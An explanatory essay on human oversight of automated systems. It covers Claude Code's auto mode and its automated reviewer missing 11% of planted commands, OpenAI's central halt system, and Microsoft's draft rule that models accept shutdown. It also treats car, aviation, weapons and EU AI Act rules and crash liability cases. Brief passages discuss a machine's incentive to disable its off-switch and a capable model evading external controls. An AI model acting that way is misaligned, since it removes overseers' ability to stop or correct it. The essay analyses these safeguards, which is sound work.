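When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file edit and shell command unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

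People who had already chosen a different default keep it, though Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Unattended runs do too, and they block any action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged that approval in advance.

Users used to have to opt in to more autonomy, but now they have to opt in to more human review. UN rules do the opposite for Level 3 cars, requiring the automation to be off every time the car starts. The case for Anthropic's default is that many users weren't really reviewing anyway. Auto mode adds protection for people who used to bypass all checks, and it sets aside the very broad approval rules that many people had written. The users who lose protection are those who read each prompt carefully and don't notice or undo the change.

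Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is another reason for someone outside Anthropic to repeat the safety tests, though it doesn't make the existing evidence wrong.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected in March that AI-based protections can give different answers to the same question. He preferred a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections. After the August announcement, he agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but pointed out that 11% of the planted commands still got past the reviewer. He wanted more independent confirmation and better ways to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

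That criticism seems right, and it applies to human review too. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage from any mistakes that both people and models miss. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security commentary, also questions how much protection approvals provide, but finds the usage data more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

### What an employer can lock

Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off, block bypass-permissions mode and forbid particular actions in every mode. A project's own settings files can't start a session in auto or bypass-permissions mode, which prevents a downloaded project from giving the agent more freedom.

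*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar controls on the company's staff. Administrators allow only the read-only and project-folder sandboxes, so employees can't choose full access. They also block some websites and keep logs of prompts, approvals and results. These logs could show how often and how quickly people approve requests, but someone would have to investigate afterwards to find out whether an approval was a mistake.

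An employer could directly measure the exercise probability for its own staff, working on their own systems, by planting harmless test prompts, as airports plant images of weapons in baggage scans. Anthropic's experiment has already shown that this is practical, since it changed only the text that the testers saw. The result would be much more relevant to the employer than a figure for hired testers.

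Some users already save their attention for risky work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code, to see each comment before it goes out. A platform manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may be unusually careful. But their approach makes sense, because they review few actions, understand what is at stake and would deal with the consequences.

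### Stopping agents from above

Beyond letting users interrupt a single agent, a company may need to stop thousands. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks all the model workloads on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and model output also stops if the system itself goes down. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reason to review its procedures after an earlier alert did not trigger the expected stop.

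The 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. The delay before that decision could be much longer, just as a driver's reaction time excludes any time before the car detects the problem. A faster halt helps most if the monitoring is good. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly presents monitoring as one of several layers, along with sandboxes and training.

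Anthropic can temporarily turn off Claude Code's auto mode from its own servers, and new sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode. If Anthropic discovered a serious flaw in its automated reviewer, it could hand the reviewing back to people this way. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that this might not be much safer, and some users would probably respond by bypassing the checks altogether.

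Microsoft wants to train its models to accept human control. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, says that models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) already includes checks for models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down.

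The draft rule addresses the problem in the off-switch game, where a machine may have an incentive to disable its switch. OpenAI's halt is meant to work from outside the model, even if the model doesn't cooperate. A company would want both, since training may fail to teach the model the rule and a capable model might find a way around an external control. Both can limit the harm from trusting an agent too soon, but neither lets a person take over the agent's work.

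### Should people review actions, plans or results?

Human approval of every action has the least support. People seem to find it tedious, many arrange to avoid it, and in the one large experiment they caught few of the commands that mattered. A single command is also hard to judge, because people may not know what it does, and even if they do, its danger can depend on what came before. OpenAI similarly argues that safety controls should assess an agent's whole run as well as its separate actions.

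Plans look more promising because they arrive less often and deal with what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Sending a plan back for more work is a normal part of using the mode, and a rejected plan may just have been too long or in the wrong order. An agent can also do something harmful that wasn't in its plan.

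Plan review might still help with the automated reviewer's most common error, misjudging what the user has agreed to. An approved plan that names the files to delete or the systems to change would give the reviewer far more to check each action against than a vague one like "clean up the project".

Reviewing results works well when people can undo them. Programmers already do this with pull requests, proposed changes that somebody reads before adding them to the main code. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared to be irreversible, though a model made that judgement and the sample included customers' test runs. Reviewing afterwards is too late for leaked passwords and deleted customer records. Reviewers also have a lot to read. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, and reviewers who approve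 dozens a week could fall into the same habits as people answering prompts.

On this evidence, people should review plans and finished work, while an automated reviewer checks routine actions inside a sandbox. People should also approve the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the main argument for having people review plans and finished work is that having them check routine actions has failed. Researchers could test the approach properly by planting a dangerous step in a plan, or a serious flaw in a finished pull request, and counting how many people notice.

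## What do regulations require of a switch?

Rules about switching between human and machine control differ on five points: who may switch, how much warning the person gets, whether anything checks that the person is ready, what happens if nobody responds, and what the system records. Three UN car regulations address all five, though some are much more precise than others.

| | Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 185 (Level 3 and above) |
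|---|---|---|---|
| Who may switch | The driver, in both directions; the car can ask the driver to take over | The driver, who is legally driving throughout | The user or the car, depending on the feature |
| Warning | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure | Alerts when the driver seems inattentive | Depends on the situation; the manufacturer has to justify it |
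| Readiness check | Seat, belt and signs of alertness, then hands and gaze | Hands and eyes | Gaze and contact with the steering wheel |
| If nobody answers | The car stops itself | Stronger alerts, then the car stops itself | The car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |
| Records | Each switch, request and stopping manoeuvre | Manufacturer's reports on safety problems | Safety data stored in the car, plus manufacturer's reports |

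### A sleeping driver under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. At first it limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only in cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop. For the higher limit, a manufacturer has to improve what the car does when the driver fails to respond, but doesn't have to show that drivers respond faster.

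The car checks that the driver is available long before it needs to hand over control. It must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it must give a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The text published by the United Nations is detailed enough to work out what happens if a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h. The table assumes the longest checking periods allowed, followed by the shortest wait allowed before the car starts to stop.

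| Time since the driver fell asleep | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request | 1.6 km |
| 49 s | Makes the request stronger and adds a vibration | 1.8 km |
| 55 s | Turns on its hazard lights and starts to slow down | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop | 2.1 km |

For most of those two kilometres, the car has no driver who can take over. A car that detects closed eyes can react much sooner, and the regulation allows it to treat the driver as unavailable at any time. But the regulation sets no maximum wait before the car begins to stop, only a minimum.

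During the stopping manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It usually has to wait three seconds before starting to change lanes, so that other drivers can see something is wrong. During the lane change it replaces its hazard lights with an indicator. Once it has stopped, it can't move off again until somebody drives it.

A driver who wakes in time can take over by holding the wheel and looking at the road. Looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task also counts as attention. An inspector can test whether the car detects these signs, though the signs don't show that the driver has understood the traffic.

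The regulation treats about 2,500 log entries as enough for six months of use. Each timestamp may be off by a second, so the measured gap between a takeover request and the driver's response may be off by two. That is accurate enough to show whether a driver responded well within the ten-second limit, but too coarse for studying reaction times that average under three seconds. The regulation leaves data access to national law, so whether anyone studies handovers that didn't end in a crash will vary by country.

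### Regulation 171 and the driver who is always driving

Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that go beyond what the older UN steering rules allowed. The version on EUR-Lex classifies them all as Level 2, so the driver remains responsible throughout and there is no legal handover to regulate. The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, and to warn a driver who seems to have stopped paying attention.

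In slides about Level 2 systems, Bocharov (2021) listed driver disengagement among the main contributors to accidents and suggested that continuous assistance could encourage drivers to keep their distance, react early to hazards and judge situations correctly. Later month-long studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers suggest that assistance instead makes drivers less attentive.

Monitoring is a reasonable response, but as the Tesla drivers showed, people can learn to satisfy the monitor. Regulation 171 can ensure that a driver looks ready to catch a hazard the car misses, but it provides no good way to check that the driver would catch it.

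### Regulation 185 and the safety case

Regulation 185 covers any car that can do all the driving under some conditions, from a motorway feature to a robotaxi. Governments voted for it in Geneva on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members, including the EU, Japan and the UK, accept each other's approvals under it. The GTR belongs to a separate 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it binds a country only once that country writes it into its own rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start that process, but can decline if it gives its reasons.

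Regulation 185 isn't in force yet either. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives members six months to object, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. More than a fifth of members would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the 62 members voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

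The regulation allows some features to depend on a fallback user and others to work without one. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says a car with a fallback user must check that person's readiness before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for a minimal risk condition.

A manufacturer can also get approval for a car that never needs a person to drive. On the day of the vote, the same UN forum amended about 90 other regulations so they would work for automated vehicles, including those with no driver's controls. A car without those controls has no switch to regulate, so its safety depends on how well it drives and stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE proposal to clarify that a car leaving its approved conditions must aim to stop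 somewhere safe, whether or not its design includes a fallback user.

The biggest difference from Regulation 157 is how a manufacturer proves that a car is safe. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. For example, it might claim that drivers will take over safely when the car reaches roadworks, and could support this with simulator trials, test drives and records from cars already in use. An authority reviews the case, audits how the company manages safety, and can run its own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these methods, and on monitoring cars in use, than on strict pass/fail tests.

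A safety case could produce better handovers than a fixed number of seconds. Unhurried drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control, so a good safety case might justify giving them half a minute before a motorway exit. The manufacturer would also have to revise the case if real drivers turned out to be slower than expected.

But a safety case is harder for an outsider to check than a ten-second rule, which takes only a stopwatch, because its value depends on how well it is reviewed. Consumer Reports (2026) warned US regulators that without independent review, safety cases could become "a documentation exercise". This is a serious worry in the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators mostly step in afterwards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, opposed making company processes part of the safety standards, arguing that outside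 review doesn't remove the subjectivity. It wanted the standards to require measurable results in defined scenarios.

The two groups agree that the regulation's main benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", needs objective criteria. A good first criterion for handovers would be the share of ordinary drivers who take over safely within the warning time after a month of using the car. Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to include whether the car issued a takeover request, along with figures for how far cars have driven automatically.

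By October 2026 regulators were already trying to repair the handover rules. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would:

- make clear that an early notice to get ready doesn't start the handover itself;
- require warnings that use more than one sense, and that get stronger if the driver doesn't respond;
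- stop films and other distractions provided by the car when the handover begins;
- have the car give up control gradually, and take it back if the person isn't driving safely;
- send the car to a safe stop if the person isn't ready when time runs out.

Regulation 157 already has versions of several of these rules. Until regulators adopt the amendments, this older regulation has more detail than the new one on how a handover should go. The proposals would also change the test of readiness from touching the steering wheel to being in a position to drive, and would require the person to respond appropriately to the handover. That last condition comes closer to testing whether the person has understood the situation.

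Another amendment covers driverless cars that still have a steering wheel. The current text could be read as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever someone aboard asks for one, even if that person is drunk or half asleep. The amendment would have the car first check whether the person is fit to drive. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) goes further in its examples of safeguards against misuse, which include disabling the manual controls while the car drives itself. This keeps a reckless passenger from taking over, but it also keeps any passenger from correcting a mistake the car hasn't detected, so it makes sense only when there is already good evidence that the car drives better than its passengers would.

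Some problems go beyond handovers. The UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about what compliance involves. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

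### When may an aircraft leave its safety pilot behind?

International law has covered optionally piloted aircraft since 1944. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, an aircraft that can fly without a pilot may do so over a country only with that country's special authorisation.

In US law, an aircraft is unmanned if nobody on board could intervene directly. An optionally piloted helicopter therefore changes legal category when its safety pilot gets out, though the machine is the same. The EU's definition also covers aircraft designed to fly without a pilot on board.

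While a pilot is aboard, the ordinary rules for automatic flight controls apply. In a large civil helicopter certified in the United States, one pilot must be able to overpower the automation, and each pilot must be able to disengage it. Airliners need a disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent, and visual and audible warnings when the autopilot disconnects. European standards are similar. These rules don't require the aircraft to check that the pilot is ready to take over.

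Aviation authorities rely on licences and training to prepare pilots to take over. Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to use a simulator to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced. Car regulations have no equivalent, so a motorist can buy a Level 3 car without ever having practised a takeover.

A civil operator generally needs permission for the particular operation before flying without a pilot on board. The main US drone rule covers only aircraft under 55 pounds, which excludes a converted helicopter. The Federal Aviation Administration considers factors such as the aircraft's size and speed, and whether it will fly over people or near airports. In the EU, the operator of a riskier drone flight submits a risk assessment to the national authority. Flights that carry people need full certification, much as conventional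 aircraft do.

Regulations set no fixed number of successful flights after which an aircraft can fly without its safety pilot. An operator may get permission to fly uncrewed over a desert long before it could fly the same software over a town. This is a sensible way to limit harm while evidence of reliability is limited. But permission to fly over a desert mostly shows that a crash there would hurt few people, so it is weak evidence that the automation is reliable.

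The US Army's optionally piloted Black Hawk is a military aircraft, so the Army decides whether it is airworthy. Civil airspace rules can still restrict where it flies.

### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this without approving every attack, by choosing the area, period and type of target and letting the weapon select individual targets. The directive doesn't define a minimum level of judgment, so two officials could apply it in good faith and reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

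Its rules on controls are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the attack or request more input from them. The department's principles for AI also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

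The directive deals separately with weapons that may attack only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets. Inaction is a much better default here than in a car, because a weapon that does nothing is usually safer than one that attacks a target no person has selected. Inaction can still cause harm if the weapon was supposed to protect somebody.

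The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts some weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but an operator must supervise these weapons and be able to stop them "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

That wording requires an override that works in time, which most rules don't. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had the controls to hold fire and didn't know when to use them. The exemption makes practical sense, since armed forces have used such defences for decades and an incoming missile leaves little time. But it removes senior review from weapons whose operators have some of the hardest decisions to make. The directive still requires realistic testing and training for these weapons, and how well the services carry those out probably matters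 more than the senior review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its results correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse a result;
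- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments have postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't directly cover most of the systems in the earlier examples. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, although the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. The Act excludes military systems. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can run commands, so the permission settings in Claude Code and Codex are mostly up to the companies that make and use these tools. The AI that looks for polyps in colonoscopies is more likely to count as high-risk.

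The list in Article 14 covers the right subjects, including knowledge as well as controls. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the provider only has to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch or how much time they should be given to look.

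The Act's duty on automation bias is the weakest part. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions and training didn't prevent this bias, so an on-screen warning probably won't reduce it much. Planting errors for operators to catch, as airports do with weapon images in X-rays, would reduce it more, but the Act doesn't specifically require this.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each reviewer missed 30% of false matches, both would miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but the second reviewer adds much less if they tend to trust the same convincing mistakes.

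Understaffing can also undermine the right not to use the system. A hospital may tell its doctors they can ignore the AI, but give them more patients than they can properly examine without it. Article 14 requires people who can oversee the system, but it doesn't require an organisation to keep enough people able to do the work without it.

### Which rules make the switch usable?

Of these rules, Regulation 157 gives motorists the most definite protection, if the test is whether an inspector could reject a system because people fail to use its switch in time. An inspector can fail a car that doesn't detect an absent driver, doesn't give the driver the required ten seconds to respond, or doesn't stop when the driver fails to respond. Much of this protection comes from relying less on the driver. Even if the exercise probability (the chance that the driver takes over in time) is low, the car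 should usually stop rather than crash. The protection doesn't help when the car fails to detect the hazard and never signals the driver to take over.

Airline rules rely more on training and testing the pilot. The disconnect button is simple, and examiners can fail a pilot who handles an emergency badly in the simulator. This works for pilots, who train regularly, but it would be very expensive to do for millions of motorists.

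Regulation 171 ensures that the driver appears attentive, which is useful but not enough to make a switch usable. Directive 3000.09 and Article 14 mainly ensure that controls exist and that the people who hold them have some training and authority. They could achieve more if the officials applying them demanded evidence that operators catch mistakes, but very little if those officials accepted a stop button and a training certificate as enough.

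Checks under Regulation 185 could be weaker or stricter than those under Regulation 157, depending on the approval authority. An authority that accepted a manufacturer's assurances about its drivers would check less than Regulation 157 requires. A demanding one could ask the manufacturer to recruit ordinary drivers, let them use the car for a month, and then stage faults on a test track, including some that trigger no warning from the car. Nothing in the idea of a safety case prevents an authority from asking for this before the October amendments.

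## Who is responsible when control has just changed hands?

Regulators decide which cars may go on the road. After a crash, courts and prosecutors have to decide who is to blame, and sometimes control changed hands only a second or two before impact.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in a 2019 article that blame in such cases tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little real control. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Air France Flight 447.

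The term "crumple zone" fits only if the person lacked control. A driver who had plenty of time and information but didn't use them isn't a crumple zone, even if the driver's guilt benefits the manufacturer.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds:

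| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software keeps changing its classification, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises the danger but delays its response for one second |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
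| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez takes the wheel, which switches off the automation |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The alarm came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, so it was useless as a takeover request.

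But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency.

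Uber had removed two other safeguards. Some months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it turned off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

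Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She had about five seconds to see Herzberg, far more time than the alarm left her. But a company that pays one person to watch a car that rarely needs help should expect that person's attention to drift. Only Vasquez, the operator, was criminally punished, though she had the least say in how Uber ran its tests.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tempe crash, the operator took control too late. A year later in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee had taken over part of the driving more than a minute before the crash. He was driving home in a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering, then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

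The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out how responsibility had shifted:

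- About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the dashboard warned that cruise control would not brake.
- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about any of them or brake.
- About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car was then some 46 metres from the Tahoe.

If McGee had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before he reached it. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

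That expectation was wrong, but the design made the system easy to misunderstand. After four years of litigation, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off automatic emergency braking, so a driver could hardly be expected to know.

Tesla also had warning that McGee misused the system. In three months of ownership, the car locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. According to the plaintiffs, Tesla recorded this but did little to restrict his use.

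In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It assessed the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

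In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the judgment isn't reversed, they want punitive damages limited to three times net compensatory damages, Electrek reports. If that means three times Tesla's share of those damages, the total would fall to about $170 million.

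The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the case for Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car also needed a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that these features weren't standard in 2019, that Florida law judges a car by the technology of its time, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause needless stops. It adds that a driver who is steering and accelerating wouldn't expect the car to take back control.

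The argument about braking is strong, but General Motors had offered the other two features on its Super Cruise system since 2017. It's harder to show that those features would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

McGee had time to act and chose to look away, so he isn't purely a crumple zone either. Holding both parties responsible, as the verdict did, seems right, although the evidence doesn't show that the split should be exactly two thirds and one third.

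### The Texas house crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had passed out. Within days, the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

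Preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) support parts of both accounts. The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July. Court documents allege that the accelerator went all the way down within six seconds and that the driver never braked, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). They also list internet searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". By mid-July, the driver hadn't entered a plea and the NTSB hadn't determined the cause, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

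The pedal data record what the driver's foot did, but not whether he was conscious. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. These findings weaken his account but don't disprove it.

If he pressed the pedal deliberately, it would be wrong to call him a moral crumple zone. If he was unconscious, the override in the data was not his decision, and investigators would have more reason to ask why the car acted on it. UN rules let a Level 3 car reduce the effect of a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and a similar protection might have helped here whatever the driver's state. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla.

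### Counting crashes after a handover

A count based on who had control at impact would attribute the Tempe crash to a human driver, because Vasquez had taken the wheel a fiftieth of a second earlier. In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order avoids this by requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Tesla uses a shorter window for the safety statistics it publishes about FSD. It counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, according to a letter from Senators Markey and Blumenthal to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). At 70 mph a car travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds and 156 metres in five.

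Suppose the automation drifts towards a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel, swerves and crashes eight seconds later. NHTSA's 30-second rule covers the crash, but Tesla leaves it out of its statistics. Even 30 seconds may be too short for some cases, since drivers in the Leeds simulator study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

A long window also catches crashes that had nothing to do with the automation, such as one in which the driver had calmly taken control 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light. For finding defects, including too many crashes is better than missing some, because investigators can discard an irrelevant report but can't examine a crash that nobody reported.

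In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles and similar obstacles, and found that, on average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. This timing has made people suspicious, but it is weak evidence that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, because a crash one second after a disconnection counts under both windows. A system that detects a problem too late to handle it would produce the same pattern.

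Missing details are a bigger problem than the length of the window. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reported crashes, and that Tesla's automatic reporting can fail when a severe crash destroys the car's communications. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate reliable crash rates from the counts.

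A fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026 shows how much can depend on records of who was in control. Police said a Tesla driver had lost control and crossed the median into an oncoming SUV. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's federal report listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Because the reporting window is 30 seconds, that status doesn't establish who was steering when the car left its lane, and Tesla's redactions make it harder to find out.

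Companies usually hold the best evidence about these crashes. Within days of the Texas crash, a Tesla executive published data that helped the company, and the NTSB later confirmed the main claim. The Washington Post reported that the plaintiffs in the Benavides case had to hire a specialist to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. Tesla denied hiding the data.

### British and German law

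The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. For a car that can drive itself on part of a journey, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how it drives. Instead, the company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like insurance and being fit to take over.

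A takeover request starts a transition period, during which the user keeps this immunity. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare to drive. The immunity ends when the user takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

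Under a 2017 change to Germany's road traffic law, the person who turns on the automation is still legally the driver but may look away from the road. The driver must take over without undue delay when the car signals a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that the automation can no longer handle the driving.

| Situation | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving normally | The user is immune from prosecution for its driving | The user is legally the driver but may look away |
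| Something is obviously wrong, but the car hasn't asked for help | The immunity continues | The driver must take over |
| The car has asked the person to take over | The immunity lasts until the transition period ends | The driver must take over without undue delay |
| A victim needs compensation | The insurer pays, and may recover the money from the manufacturer | The owner's insurer normally pays, up to a legal limit, and may recover the money from the manufacturer |

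The two laws differ most when the machine fails without warning. German law could hold a driver responsible for failing to notice thick fog, even though it had allowed the driver to look away. A court would have to decide whether the fog should have been obvious to someone watching a film, for example. British law instead holds the company responsible, which gives the company a much stronger reason to build a car that detects fog.

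German law is more useful on evidence because it requires the car to store the time and its position whenever control changes or it issues a takeover request. Victims can get these data if they need them for a claim.

When it launched Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for motorway traffic, in 2022, Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving. Drivers would still be responsible for ignoring a takeover request or misusing the system.

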